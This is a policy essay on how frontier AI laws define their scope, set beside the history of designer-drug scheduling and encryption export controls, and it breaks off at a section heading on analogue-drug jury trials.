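# Defining frontier AI in law, with lessons from designer drug and encryption controls

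## What a legal definition must do, and how frontier AI is defined now

Frontier AI laws are statutes and executive orders that single out the most advanced general-purpose AI models and set rules for the companies that develop them. The earliest US example was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded. The European Union followed with its AI Act in 2024, California with SB 53 in September 2025, New York with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Each law has to state which models it covers, but a model belongs to the frontier only by comparison with its rivals, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral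 and DeepSeek, and noted that the list changes constantly.

Legislators have faced this difficulty before. For decades chemists have sold designer drugs, which act like a banned drug but fall outside the wording of the ban, and legislatures have rewritten their drug laws to catch up. Governments also restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, while programmers kept writing stronger ciphers. Drafters in both fields tried most of the drafting methods that now appear in AI statutes.

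### The job of a definition

The definition in a frontier AI law determines which developers must comply. If a developer's model meets the definition, the developer must publish documents and report accidents; otherwise, it may ignore the statute.

A legal definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the legislature did not mean to regulate. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calls the result "a compliance tax" in its August 2026 commentary *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, because developers must write risk frameworks and pay for audits even though their models pose nothing resembling a catastrophic risk. A definition is under-inclusive when it omits things the legislature meant to cover, leaving the developer of a dangerous model with no duties under the law. The same definition can make both errors, and it can cover one model while excluding another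 with identical abilities.

A legal definition must also be clear, because one that describes exactly the right group can still leave its members unsure whether it applies to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when a definition is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, while others do less by mistake and face punishment. According to the paper, the public gets weaker compliance and more lawsuits. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised the problem of clarity when she signed her own state's bill. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amendments.

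Some vagueness remains. In New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a new report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. Crowell & Moring's law firm alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Illinois act does not define "substantial". Large developers must instead explain, in safety frameworks they write themselves, how they decide whether a change is substantial.

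### Five ways to draw the line

A drafter can list items by name. A class definition describes a chemical or technical structure and covers every item that fits it, named or not. A similarity clause extends control to anything "substantially similar" to a listed item. An effects-based definition covers anything that has a specified effect, whatever it consists of. A numerical threshold applies the rule to anything above a set value of a measurable quantity.

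| Line drawn by | Drugs | Encryption | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The US Controlled Substances Act lists heroin | In 1992 US officials agreed to quick export approval for software using two named ciphers, RC2 and RC4 | Texas barred the DeepSeek app from state devices in 2025 |
| Structure | British law bans families of compounds that share a chemical skeleton | US export rules describe "symmetric" and "asymmetric" algorithms | US state laws cover only a "foundation model", a general model adaptable to many tasks |
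| Similarity | A US law of 1986 reaches substances "substantially similar" to a listed one | US rules of 1996 eased exports of the DES cipher with 56-bit keys, or anything of equivalent strength | A 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, reached models with "similar or greater performance" than a benchmark group |
| Effect | Britain's 2016 act covers substances capable of producing a psychoactive effect | The US munitions list covered systems capable of keeping information secret | The EU covers models with "high impact capabilities" |
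| Number | The 2018 US farm law separated hemp from marijuana at 0.3 percent THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis | US export rules single out symmetric keys longer than 56 bits | California's line is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training |

Most statutes mix these. The 1992 arrangement for RC2 and RC4 also capped the key length, and the state AI laws attach their number to a class definition. Statutes mix them because a number is easy to apply but may have little to do with danger. A description of effects addresses the danger directly but requires testing, and experts may disagree about the results.

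### Training compute, fine-tuning and distillation

The main measure in AI law is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications. One such calculation, on numbers with a decimal point, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is counted in FLOPs. Sexton compares this to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute measures the amount of work, so a slow computer and a fast one that train the same model in the same way produce the same figure.

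California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach California's threshold. Ten thousand such chips running nonstop at full speed would need about 116 days.

Lawmakers have no direct way to measure a model's danger, so they use training compute as a proxy. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins and so know early whether the law will apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the weakness of this approach is that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. The measure can fail if either relationship does not hold.

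Cheaper ways of producing a strong model complicate the compute count. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example to make it better at legal work, and usually costs far less than the original training. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, reproducing much of its behavior with a fraction of the compute. A distilled model can therefore fall well below a threshold that the stronger model exceeds. The state laws add the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning to the total. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first version of New York's law also covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that language.

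### The definitions in December 2026

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adopt California's wording. The duties fall on whoever trains such a model, so a company that only uses one is not a "frontier developer". All three laws reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

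The EU defines the regulated class by capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to qualify, but its developer may rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below that threshold. In the American states, a compute threshold alone determines whether a model is covered.

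US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold for frontier AI based on classified tests of hacking ability, instead of specifying a number.

South Korea also has a frontier AI law, although lists of such laws often leave it out. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, a model must meet three conditions: training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, cutting-edge technology, and a likely broad impact on fundamental rights.

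The New York and Illinois acts have been enacted but do not take effect until January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal in November. For the EU, activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the duties of providers whose models are covered. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that a provider must tell the Commission once the provider knows that a model in development belongs to the covered class.

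| Law and status | Key words | What coverage entails | Text or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | A transparency report with each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protections; large frontier developers also publish a safety framework | Counsel Stack; Crowell & Moring |
| New York RAISE Act as amended in March 2026, effective January 1, 2027 | Same words | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; large frontier developers also publish a framework, send in summaries of risks from internal use (by default every three months), register, and share the regulator's costs | New York State Senate |
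| Illinois SB 315, effective January 1, 2027 | Same words | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; from 2028, large frontier developers also need a framework and a yearly independent audit | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, Article 51, with Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | "high impact capabilities", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents | European Commission; activeMind.legal |
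| South Korea AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026 | 10^26 FLOP or more, "cutting-edge AI technology", wide impact on rights | Submit risk assessments, mitigation results and a risk-management system to the science ministry | Shin & Kim |
| US Executive Order 14409, signed June 2, 2026 | "covered frontier model", set by "advanced cyber capabilities" | No binding duty; developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model | White House |

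Enforcement powers over covered developers vary widely. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same ceilings for Illinois. The EU can fine a provider €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Its AI Office can also request that a provider withdraw or recall a model.

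South Korea caps its fines at 30 million won, about $20,300. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* describes a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry will generally not impose fines except after serious harm such as loss of life. The ministry may have had nobody to fine. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the government believed no model in the world met its test. Yet the Center for Data Innovation dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025. Either the ministry did not accept that estimate or the two extra conditions excluded every model above 10^26 FLOP.

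The American federal definition may well cover some models, but outsiders cannot tell which. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any mandatory license.

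### How drugs, encryption and AI differ

Drug law deals with many makers, most of them hidden, and a conviction can mean years in prison. If a definition is overly broad or unclear, someone can go to prison without fair warning. US courts guard against this with the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which invalidates a law if people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Courts apply the doctrine more strictly to criminal laws than to civil ones. Gaps in a definition are also a problem, because sellers look for them.

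Banks and ordinary computer users needed the same encryption that intelligence agencies hoped to keep from foreign targets. The United States left domestic use free but required licenses for export, with criminal penalties for violations. A definition that covered too much hurt lawful trade, because a software company had to weaken the version it sold abroad or lose the sale to a foreign rival. One that covered too little was hard to fix, since anyone could copy a program once it had left the country.

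Frontier AI has few developers, and they are publicly known. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in July 2026. The law mostly requires paperwork from their developers, and regulators can talk to them directly. The EU's AI Office starts with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves fines for cases where these fail.

For these reasons, an AI definition has more room for some errors than a drug definition does. If New York's law covered a smaller company by mistake, the company would have to publish seven items with each new model, including the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It could put them in the model card, which developers commonly publish anyway. It would also have to report serious incidents. Training a model above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million in 2024, so the added expense would be small by comparison, and nobody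 would go to prison because the threshold was set in the wrong place. A crude numerical threshold is therefore tolerable here, though it would be hard to defend in a drug statute. Some vagueness is also tolerable, at least while the penalties remain civil and the developer can ask the regulator before acting.

Under-inclusion deserves more worry. A drug schedule that misses one compound still covers hundreds of others, but there are only a handful of frontier models, so an AI law that misses one may miss much of the danger that prompted it. The state laws address single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The regulator has the advantage over a narcotics officer of usually knowing who developed the missed model.

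That room for error could shrink. Epoch AI, a research group cited by the Center for Data Innovation, projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Mistaken coverage would then affect more companies, and Illinois will be adding audits to what covered companies must do. Distillation could also bring in small, little-known developers. A group like that could distill a powerful model and would probably stay under 10^26 FLOP. Even if it did not, New York's civil penalties for missing reports apply only to large frontier developers.

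## Naming items one by one or by structural class

A law gives people the clearest notice of what it covers when it lists items by name. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, and a chemist can check whether a compound is listed. Schedule I, the strictest, holds substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller about 50 times as potent as heroin, is in Schedule II because hospitals use it.

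That precision also makes a list easy to evade. Brown explains in *Stranger Than Fiction*, a law review comment on designer drugs, that until 1986 the federal government presumed any unscheduled drug to be legal. It identified scheduled drugs by their exact molecular structure, so a manufacturer could make a legal product by changing one part of the molecule. In the early 1980s, chemists in California sold variants of fentanyl this way, and nearly 100 people had died by the time drug agents worked out what the chemists were making. One congressman testified that about $500 worth of chemicals and equipment could make enough of one designer drug to net $2 million on the street.

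### How a drug gets onto the list

In the United States, Congress can add a drug to the list of controlled substances by passing a law. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can also add one, but it must first ask health officials for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs eight factors, including how the drug acts on the body, who abuses it and how widely. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the FDA's scientific findings bind the DEA, and if the FDA recommends against control, the DEA cannot add the drug. The DEA then conducts a formal rulemaking, and a court can review the result.

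In 1984 Congress added a faster route for drugs that pose an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The DEA considers only three of the eight factors, gives 30 days' notice, and puts the drug in Schedule I for up to two years, or up to three if proceedings to schedule it permanently are pending. DEA officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, that this still usually takes more than a year for one new fentanyl variant, partly because it is hard to document the harm done by a drug that few laboratories can detect (*Synthetic Opioids*, 2021).

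Britain has a similar pair of routes. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers consult an expert body, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, and Parliament then approves an order placing the drug in Class A, B or C. Since 2011 ministers have also been able to make a temporary class drug order, which takes effect before Parliament votes on it and lasts up to 12 months. The temporary order makes it a crime to supply the drug but not to possess it for personal use. The first such order, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a substitute for ketamine. Parliament made that ban permanent in February 2013, before the temporary order expired.

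New drugs still arrive faster than either country can list them. The DEA identified 26 new fentanyl variants between January 2016 and January 2018, about one a month. Because each listing takes more than a year, a dozen new variants could appear while the agency dealt with one, although it could work on several at once. The EU's drug agency counted 50 psychoactive substances that first appeared in Europe in 2025, about one a week, and was monitoring 1,050 altogether (EUDA, 2026).

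Naming requires somebody to examine each drug, an advantage these figures don't show. In 1985 the DEA temporarily listed two fentanyl variants, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, because their structure resembled that of banned drugs. Further study found no sign that either had potential for abuse, and the agency removed both in 1986. The stimulant TFMPP spent 18 months in Schedule I, from September 2002 to March 2004, before health officials declined to recommend keeping it there. In each case the DEA could correct the mistake by deleting a name.

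### Describing a family

A class definition describes a core, the part of the molecule that every member shares, and lists which changes to it are covered and at which positions. If a definition lists ten chemical groups that can be attached at each of three positions, it covers 1,000 compounds (10 × 10 × 10), most of which nobody has ever made. If a seller swaps one listed group for another, the new compound is already illegal.

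On February 6, 2018, the DEA used its emergency power to control a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances". It modeled the definition on one that Britain had applied to fentanyl variants since 1986. A substance belongs to the class if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes. U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), known as the HALT Fentanyl Act, lists the same five changes. Three of them cover replacing a given part of the molecule with any other part of the same general kind. The other two cover attaching chemical groups from a closed list, with eight types listed for one section of the molecule and ten for another.

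The number of permitted changes is a poor guide to how much a class covers. China adopted its own fentanyl class in May 2019 with only four permitted changes, yet American officials told the GAO that it was slightly broader than the US class.

The American class has three further rules. First, a substance that already has its own entry in a schedule stays in that schedule, so fentanyl remains a Schedule II medicine. Second, the attorney general may publish a list of known members, but an unlisted substance is still illegal if it fits the description. Third, the substance's effect is irrelevant. A prosecutor has to show which molecule the defendant had, whereas under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986 the prosecutor must also persuade each jury that the substance resembles a banned drug.

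### Why the fentanyl class needed an act of Congress

The emergency order could last only two years. To make it permanent by the ordinary route, the DEA needed the eight-factor evaluation, but the class contains thousands of chemicals whose effects nobody knows. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, health officials suggested to Congress in January 2020 that individual findings on so many substances were not feasible. The procedure is designed to evaluate one drug at a time, so it is poorly suited to a class definition, which is useful because it covers drugs that nobody has examined.

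Congress can schedule drugs without an evaluation. It extended the order in February 2020 and several more times after that, then permanently scheduled the class on July 16, 2025.

The main objection is that Congress has banned substances without knowing what they do. Some may be harmless and a few may be useful. Remifentanil, a painkiller that surgeons rely on, fits the statute's definition of the class and is excluded from Schedule I only because the DEA had already listed it by name in Schedule II. Researchers also told the GAO that the fentanyl class might contain a drug like naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Naloxone itself falls outside the class, but it is structurally close to other opioids.

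There is little evidence on how often this happens. By March 2021 health officials had evaluated 15 members of the class, and all 15 were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. But the DEA had mostly found its candidates through police laboratories, and drug sellers choose compounds that work, so these 15 are a poor guide to the thousands nobody has sold. By contrast, of 31 fentanyl variants that the DEA had scheduled by name and that would otherwise have fitted the class, five had medical uses. That sample is skewed too, because it includes medicines that companies had developed. Neither sample supports a confident estimate, but five out of 31 is too many to dismiss the objection.

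People can also go to prison over an untested compound. The HALT Act applies the mandatory minimum sentences for fentanyl variants to members of the class, and 100 grams of a mixture containing any detectable amount of one can bring at least ten years in prison. One advocacy group told the GAO about at least three prosecutions after 2018 over benzylfentanyl, which the DEA had cleared in 1986 and deliberately left out of the class.

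Correcting the definition is harder than correcting a list. Someone must prove that a substance is safe or useful, and the research has to take place under Schedule I restrictions. The HALT Act eases these for researchers already registered to work with Schedule I or II drugs, who can start 30 days after notifying the DEA if the work has certain federal funding or FDA permission. A federal working group had also proposed that the DEA remove harmless compounds within 90 days of a finding by health officials, but the act includes no fast process for removing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Plaintiffs in a marijuana case calculated that petitions to reclassify a drug through the ordinary process took about nine years on average.

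Officials disagreed about whether the class should have included a test of effect. The DEA wanted structure alone, because otherwise nobody would know whether a new compound was illegal until a laboratory had studied it. Health officials replied that a test of effect would keep out harmless compounds. Congress had combined the two in 2012 for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis. A compound had to fit one of five structural classes and also act on the same brain receptor as THC. The health officials had the better argument for a criminal statute with long minimum sentences. The DEA's concern about certainty is real, but uncertainty would mostly delay prosecutions, whereas a purely structural rule could expose defendants to those sentences over harmless compounds.

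### Whether the fentanyl class worked

The GAO compared police laboratory reports from before and after the 2018 order. Reports of fentanyl variants without their own schedule entry fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. Much of that drop occurred because the DEA had listed 11 variants by name shortly before the order, which excluded them from the later total. Those 11 produced 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. Including them raises the later total to 5,852, about 17 percent below the earlier one.

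The number of new variants is better evidence. The DEA found 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it. Those 12 also appeared in few reports. Acryl fentanyl, an older variant, had generated more than four times as many reports in 2016 and 2017 as all 12 combined. The GAO did not credit the American order with the decline, because China was a main source of these drugs and its own class ban took effect during the same period. DEA officials did credit the order, but acknowledged that other causes contributed.

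Prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the class itself by December 2020. Federal fentanyl cases rose from 895 in fiscal 2019 to 3,639 in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. Most likely, the class removed the legal advantage of inventing a new variant, and traffickers carried on with ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal.

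### Synthetic cannabinoids in Britain and China

Synthetic cannabinoids are a harder test of definitions by structural class than fentanyl variants, because they have many different cores, whereas fentanyl variants share one. Brown reports that Britain's advisory council had identified 171 synthetic cannabinoids in 2009, when only five were on a list of banned substances.

Britain wrote its first class definition for synthetic cannabinoids in December 2009 and added others in February 2013 and December 2016. For the third, the drafters divided an early compound, JWH-018, into four parts. The definition covered any compound with those parts, or specified replacements for them, "linked together in a similar manner". The drafters knew this was broad, so they excepted a dozen substances by name, including two medicines unrelated to cannabis, atorvastatin for high cholesterol and losartan for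 high blood pressure.

Despite the exceptions, the definition caught other medicines and many research compounds, so laboratories that held them now possessed controlled drugs. Parliament narrowed the wording in November 2019, almost three years later. A list of exceptions protects only the products that someone remembers to check, and an experimental compound may not have a name that a drafter would recognize.

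China's ban, by contrast, was too narrow. From July 1, 2021, it covered all synthetic cannabinoids built on any of seven core structures, a major step because Chinese laboratories supplied much of the world market. Sellers responded with new cores, and forensic laboratories were soon reporting a family they called the OXIZIDs, whose core was not among the seven. Others followed. Because small changes to a compound no longer avoided the ban, manufacturers made larger ones, and users got compounds that doctors knew even less about.

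A drafter could respond to China's experience by describing the core more loosely, but that was how Britain came to regulate cholesterol drugs.

Nitazenes, a group of opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, are the latest family that governments have moved to ban as a class. European authorities detected 380 tablets containing them in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024, according to EUDA's full annual report (2026). The DEA began by naming individual nitazenes, one in 2020 and seven more in 2022. Britain banned 14 by name in March 2024, then switched to a class definition in January 2025. China's class ban followed in July 2025. The tablet counts end before either class ban began, so they cannot show whether the bans worked. EUDA already lists another family of potent opioids, the orphines, alongside the nitazenes.

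### Defining AI by how it is built

If the law named frontier models one by one, developers would know exactly which models it covered. But a process that took a year per entry, like the DEA's, would mostly regulate models that their developers had already replaced.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained a description closer to a chemical class. As quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it covered a model that is "trained on broad data", "generally uses self-supervision", has "at least tens of billions of parameters" and works across many contexts. The model also had to perform well at tasks that threaten security, or be easy to modify to do so. Companies never had to rely on this description because the order's reporting duties used an interim compute threshold instead.

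A model's parameters are mainly its weights, and its architecture is the design that determines how those numbers combine to produce an answer. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, but the order did not mention it, and neither do the California or EU definitions. This was sensible, because a law limited to transformers would have the same weakness as China's seven cores. AI developers could move outside its scope without trying to evade it, since they change designs whenever a new one works better.

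The parameter count is nearly as unreliable. In a design called mixture of experts, a model holds many parameters but uses only a small share of them for each word. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion at a time. It meets the order's threshold of "tens of billions" if all its parameters count, but falls well short if only those in use do, and the order did not specify which count applied. Developers can also get more ability from fewer parameters by training a small model for longer or distilling a large one into it.

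Used alone, the count would also cover too many models. Engineers at Meta described in 2021 how they could train recommendation models, the software that picks posts and advertisements, with up to 12 trillion parameters. Most of those parameters store facts about users and items. Such a model cannot write text or code, so it could not produce a computer virus. The order's other conditions would have excluded it, much as Britain's named exceptions excluded atorvastatin.

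In self-supervision, such as next-word prediction, the training data supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label it. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model attempts a task and a program or person scores the attempt. A future model that learned mainly this way might not satisfy the order's wording, but the word "generally" leaves this unclear. It could mean that the model trains mostly by self-supervision, or only that models of this type usually do, in which case the phrase is not a requirement.

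The EU's AI Act handles the same idea better. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, "including where" it is trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision at scale. Because this kind of training is an example rather than a condition, the definition still works if training methods change.

Each added condition widens a definition if the conditions are joined with "or" and narrows it if they are joined with "and". A substance enters the fentanyl class through any one of five changes. Executive Order 14110 joined its conditions with "and", so a model that did not meet the parameter threshold was outside the definition however dangerous it was. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes parameter counts and dataset size as somewhat useful backups to training compute, which tracks performance more closely and is harder to manipulate.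 They work as backups only if the drafter joins them to the compute threshold with "or". The EU does something similar by making the parameter count one of seven criteria that the Commission weighs when it considers a model's capabilities.

| Wording | Where it appears | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|
| "at least tens of billions of parameters" | Executive Order 14110 | Likely to fail, because a new design may need fewer parameters or use them differently |
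| "generally uses self-supervision" | Executive Order 14110 | Survives a new design, but may fail if the training method changes too |
| "including where" trained with self-supervision | EU AI Act | Survives, because it is only an example |
| Trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks | California, New York and Illinois | Survives, though it covers thousands of ordinary models unless a number narrows it |

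The wording that lasts longest is also the least selective. The phrase "adaptable to many tasks" will probably still describe frontier models in ten years, but it also describes small models that run on a phone. The state laws therefore use their class definition to exclude specialized software and the compute threshold to identify frontier models.

### China's list of AI technologies

China is extending the older method of listing items to AI exports. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export is either banned or restricted, meaning that companies need permission. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* reports that the ministry first added AI entries to the restricted part in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. One entry was "personalized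 information push service technology based on data analysis", which is a fair description of TikTok's video feed. The ministry had one company's product in mind but described it by function instead of naming it.

The draft revision of October 16, 2026, is much larger. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 40 additions, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The AI items range from advanced large models to agents, according to Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). The draft applies when a company deploys overseas a model containing restricted technology. It does not apply when foreign customers only send requests to a model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

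Some entries in the draft depend on how a chip is built. For example, it lists design technology for "2.5-dimensional" and "3-dimensional" AI chips, which pack several pieces of silicon side by side or in a stack. If chipmakers found a better arrangement, the ministry would have to add it to the list, just as drug officials must add each new chemical core.

By contrast, the prohibited AI entries that Global Times describes identify a model by its training data and an agent by its customer, so they would still apply if developers replaced the transformer. They cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defense, core government affairs or critical information infrastructure. This is a reasonable way to protect state secrets but a poor way to identify the most capable models, because a stronger model trained only on public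 data and sold to a bank would fall outside both entries.

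## Covering close variants: the "substantially similar" test for drugs

A class definition covers only the family its drafters described, so sellers could get around China's by using a core other than the seven it listed. In 1986 the US Congress tried to cover every family at once. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act, applies to any drug close enough to one already on the list. Juries decide what is close enough in each trial, and defendants have long argued that nobody can know the answer before the verdict.

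### What counts as an analogue

Judge Collins (2023), in *United States v. Galecki*, quotes the act's three-part definition of a "controlled substance analogue". Part (i) requires a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Part (ii) requires a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug. Part (iii) is met if a person claims or intends that the substance will have such an effect, even if it has none. The same powder can therefore meet part (iii) when sold by one person but not when sold by another.

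If the seller intends people to consume an analogue, the law treats it as a Schedule I drug, even when the drug it resembles is in Schedule II. For example, before the law scheduled fentanyl variants as a class, an unlisted variant could fall under stricter rules than fentanyl itself.

Congress joined the three parts with "or", so on a literal reading any one of them is enough. A chemical with a completely different structure would count if its effect matched, and a harmless one would count if only its structure resembled a banned drug's. Most appeals courts have rejected that reading and require a similar structure plus one of the two kinds of effect. The trial judge in *United States v. Roberts* (FindLaw), a New York case, found some support for the narrower reading in the grammar, because parts (ii) and (iii) begin with "which", and that word might refer back to "chemical structure" in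 part (i). Prosecutors argued for the broad reading in that case and lost. They have since conceded the point repeatedly, and the Supreme Court left it undecided in 2015.

### "Not for human consumption"

The act applies only "to the extent intended for human consumption". This condition protects ordinary industry, since a factory may need a solvent that resembles a listed drug. Sellers tried to avoid the act by printing "not for human consumption" on their packets.

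Zencense Incenseworks, a Florida company with about 140 employees in mid-2012, sold "spice", plant material that was treated with a synthetic cannabinoid and that people smoked, as potpourri. Employees had to say "aromas" because "flavors" suggested that people might put the product in their mouths, and one testified that the owners would have fired anyone who used the wrong word. The sales script had staff ask each shop whether it sold pipes and end the call if it didn't. Zencense charged about $7.50 a gram for varieties such as "DefCon 5 Total Annihilation", more than 90 times the price of real potpourri.

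Jurors did not have to accept the label and could consider how the business ran. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also treated the label as evidence of concealment, because the owners knew that customers smoked the product. Concealment helps to prove that a seller knew the drug was illegal.

### Forbes and Roberts

The void-for-vagueness doctrine comes from the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. It requires that a law give fair notice of what it prohibits and not allow arbitrary enforcement, two tests that courts in the analogue cases take from the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Kolender v. Lawson*. A defendant can challenge a law on its face, meaning in all its uses, or only as applied to particular facts. Most challenges to the Analogue Act are as-applied, so a defendant who won one would defeat the act only for a single molecule.

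In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal trial court in Colorado held the act void as applied to alphaethyltryptamine, a stimulant. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, by defense lawyers Felman, Yanes and Breslow, quotes the court's reason, which was that scientists disagreed "even on the methodology" for judging structural similarity. A defendant therefore could not tell beforehand whether a sale would be a crime.

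*Roberts* began the same way. A New York health food store sold 1,4-butanediol, an industrial solvent that also acts as a depressant, and prosecutors called it an analogue of GHB, which Congress had put in Schedule I in 2000. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the chemists on both sides agreed that the two molecules differ by two atoms, that one is an alcohol and the other an acid, and that the body converts the solvent into GHB. They disagreed only about whether this made the two substantially similar. The trial judge dismissed the charges in 2002, reasoning that a layperson could not be expected to know what chemists could not agree on.

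In 2004 the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, reinstated the charges. It doubted that a close match between structures on paper would always be enough, since changing one or two atoms can transform how a substance behaves. It also declined to hold that conversion in the body was enough on its own. It decided that the two features together made the similarity obvious, whatever the experts thought. In a less obvious case, it said, disagreement among experts might matter. The ruling covered 1,4-butanediol but gave little guidance to anyone whose product had only one of the two features.

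### What the defendant must know

Federal drug law punishes people who act "knowingly or intentionally". In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which involved a man who sold stimulants known as bath salts, the Supreme Court decided what a seller of an analogue must know. Prosecutors can show either that the defendant knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even without knowing which substance it was, or that the defendant knew the features that make it an analogue, even without having heard of the Analogue Act.

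Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence to prove that a defendant knew a substance was illegal. The Court's examples include hiding from the police, knowing that customs officers would seize the product, and knowing that it gives a high similar to a controlled drug's.

Later in 2015, the Tenth Circuit limited the use of that last kind of evidence in *United States v. Makkar*. Two Oklahoma shopkeepers had sold incense containing an alleged analogue of JWH-018, the synthetic cannabinoid in early spice products. The trial judge told jurors that if the men knew the incense had similar effects, jurors could infer that the men also knew it had a similar structure. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that this was an error because drugs with similar effects can have different structures. Although nobody had asked the court to rule on vagueness, Gorsuch called it "an open question"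 what a substantially similar structure is.

The Second Circuit rejected a direct attack on the phrase "substantially similar" in *United States v. Demott* (2018). In *United States v. Lawton* (2019), it applied that decision to α-PVP, another stimulant, and explained that many laws set standards without numbers. Lawton's lawyers had read *Roberts* to require both that a drug visibly resemble a listed drug and that the body convert it into one, and the body does not convert α-PVP into a listed drug. The court replied that it had only described an easy case in *Roberts*. Those two features, the closest the court had come to a measure of similarity, thus became optional. Prosecutors need no particular kind of proof, and the jury decides whether the drugs are substantially similar.

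### Four juries and one molecule

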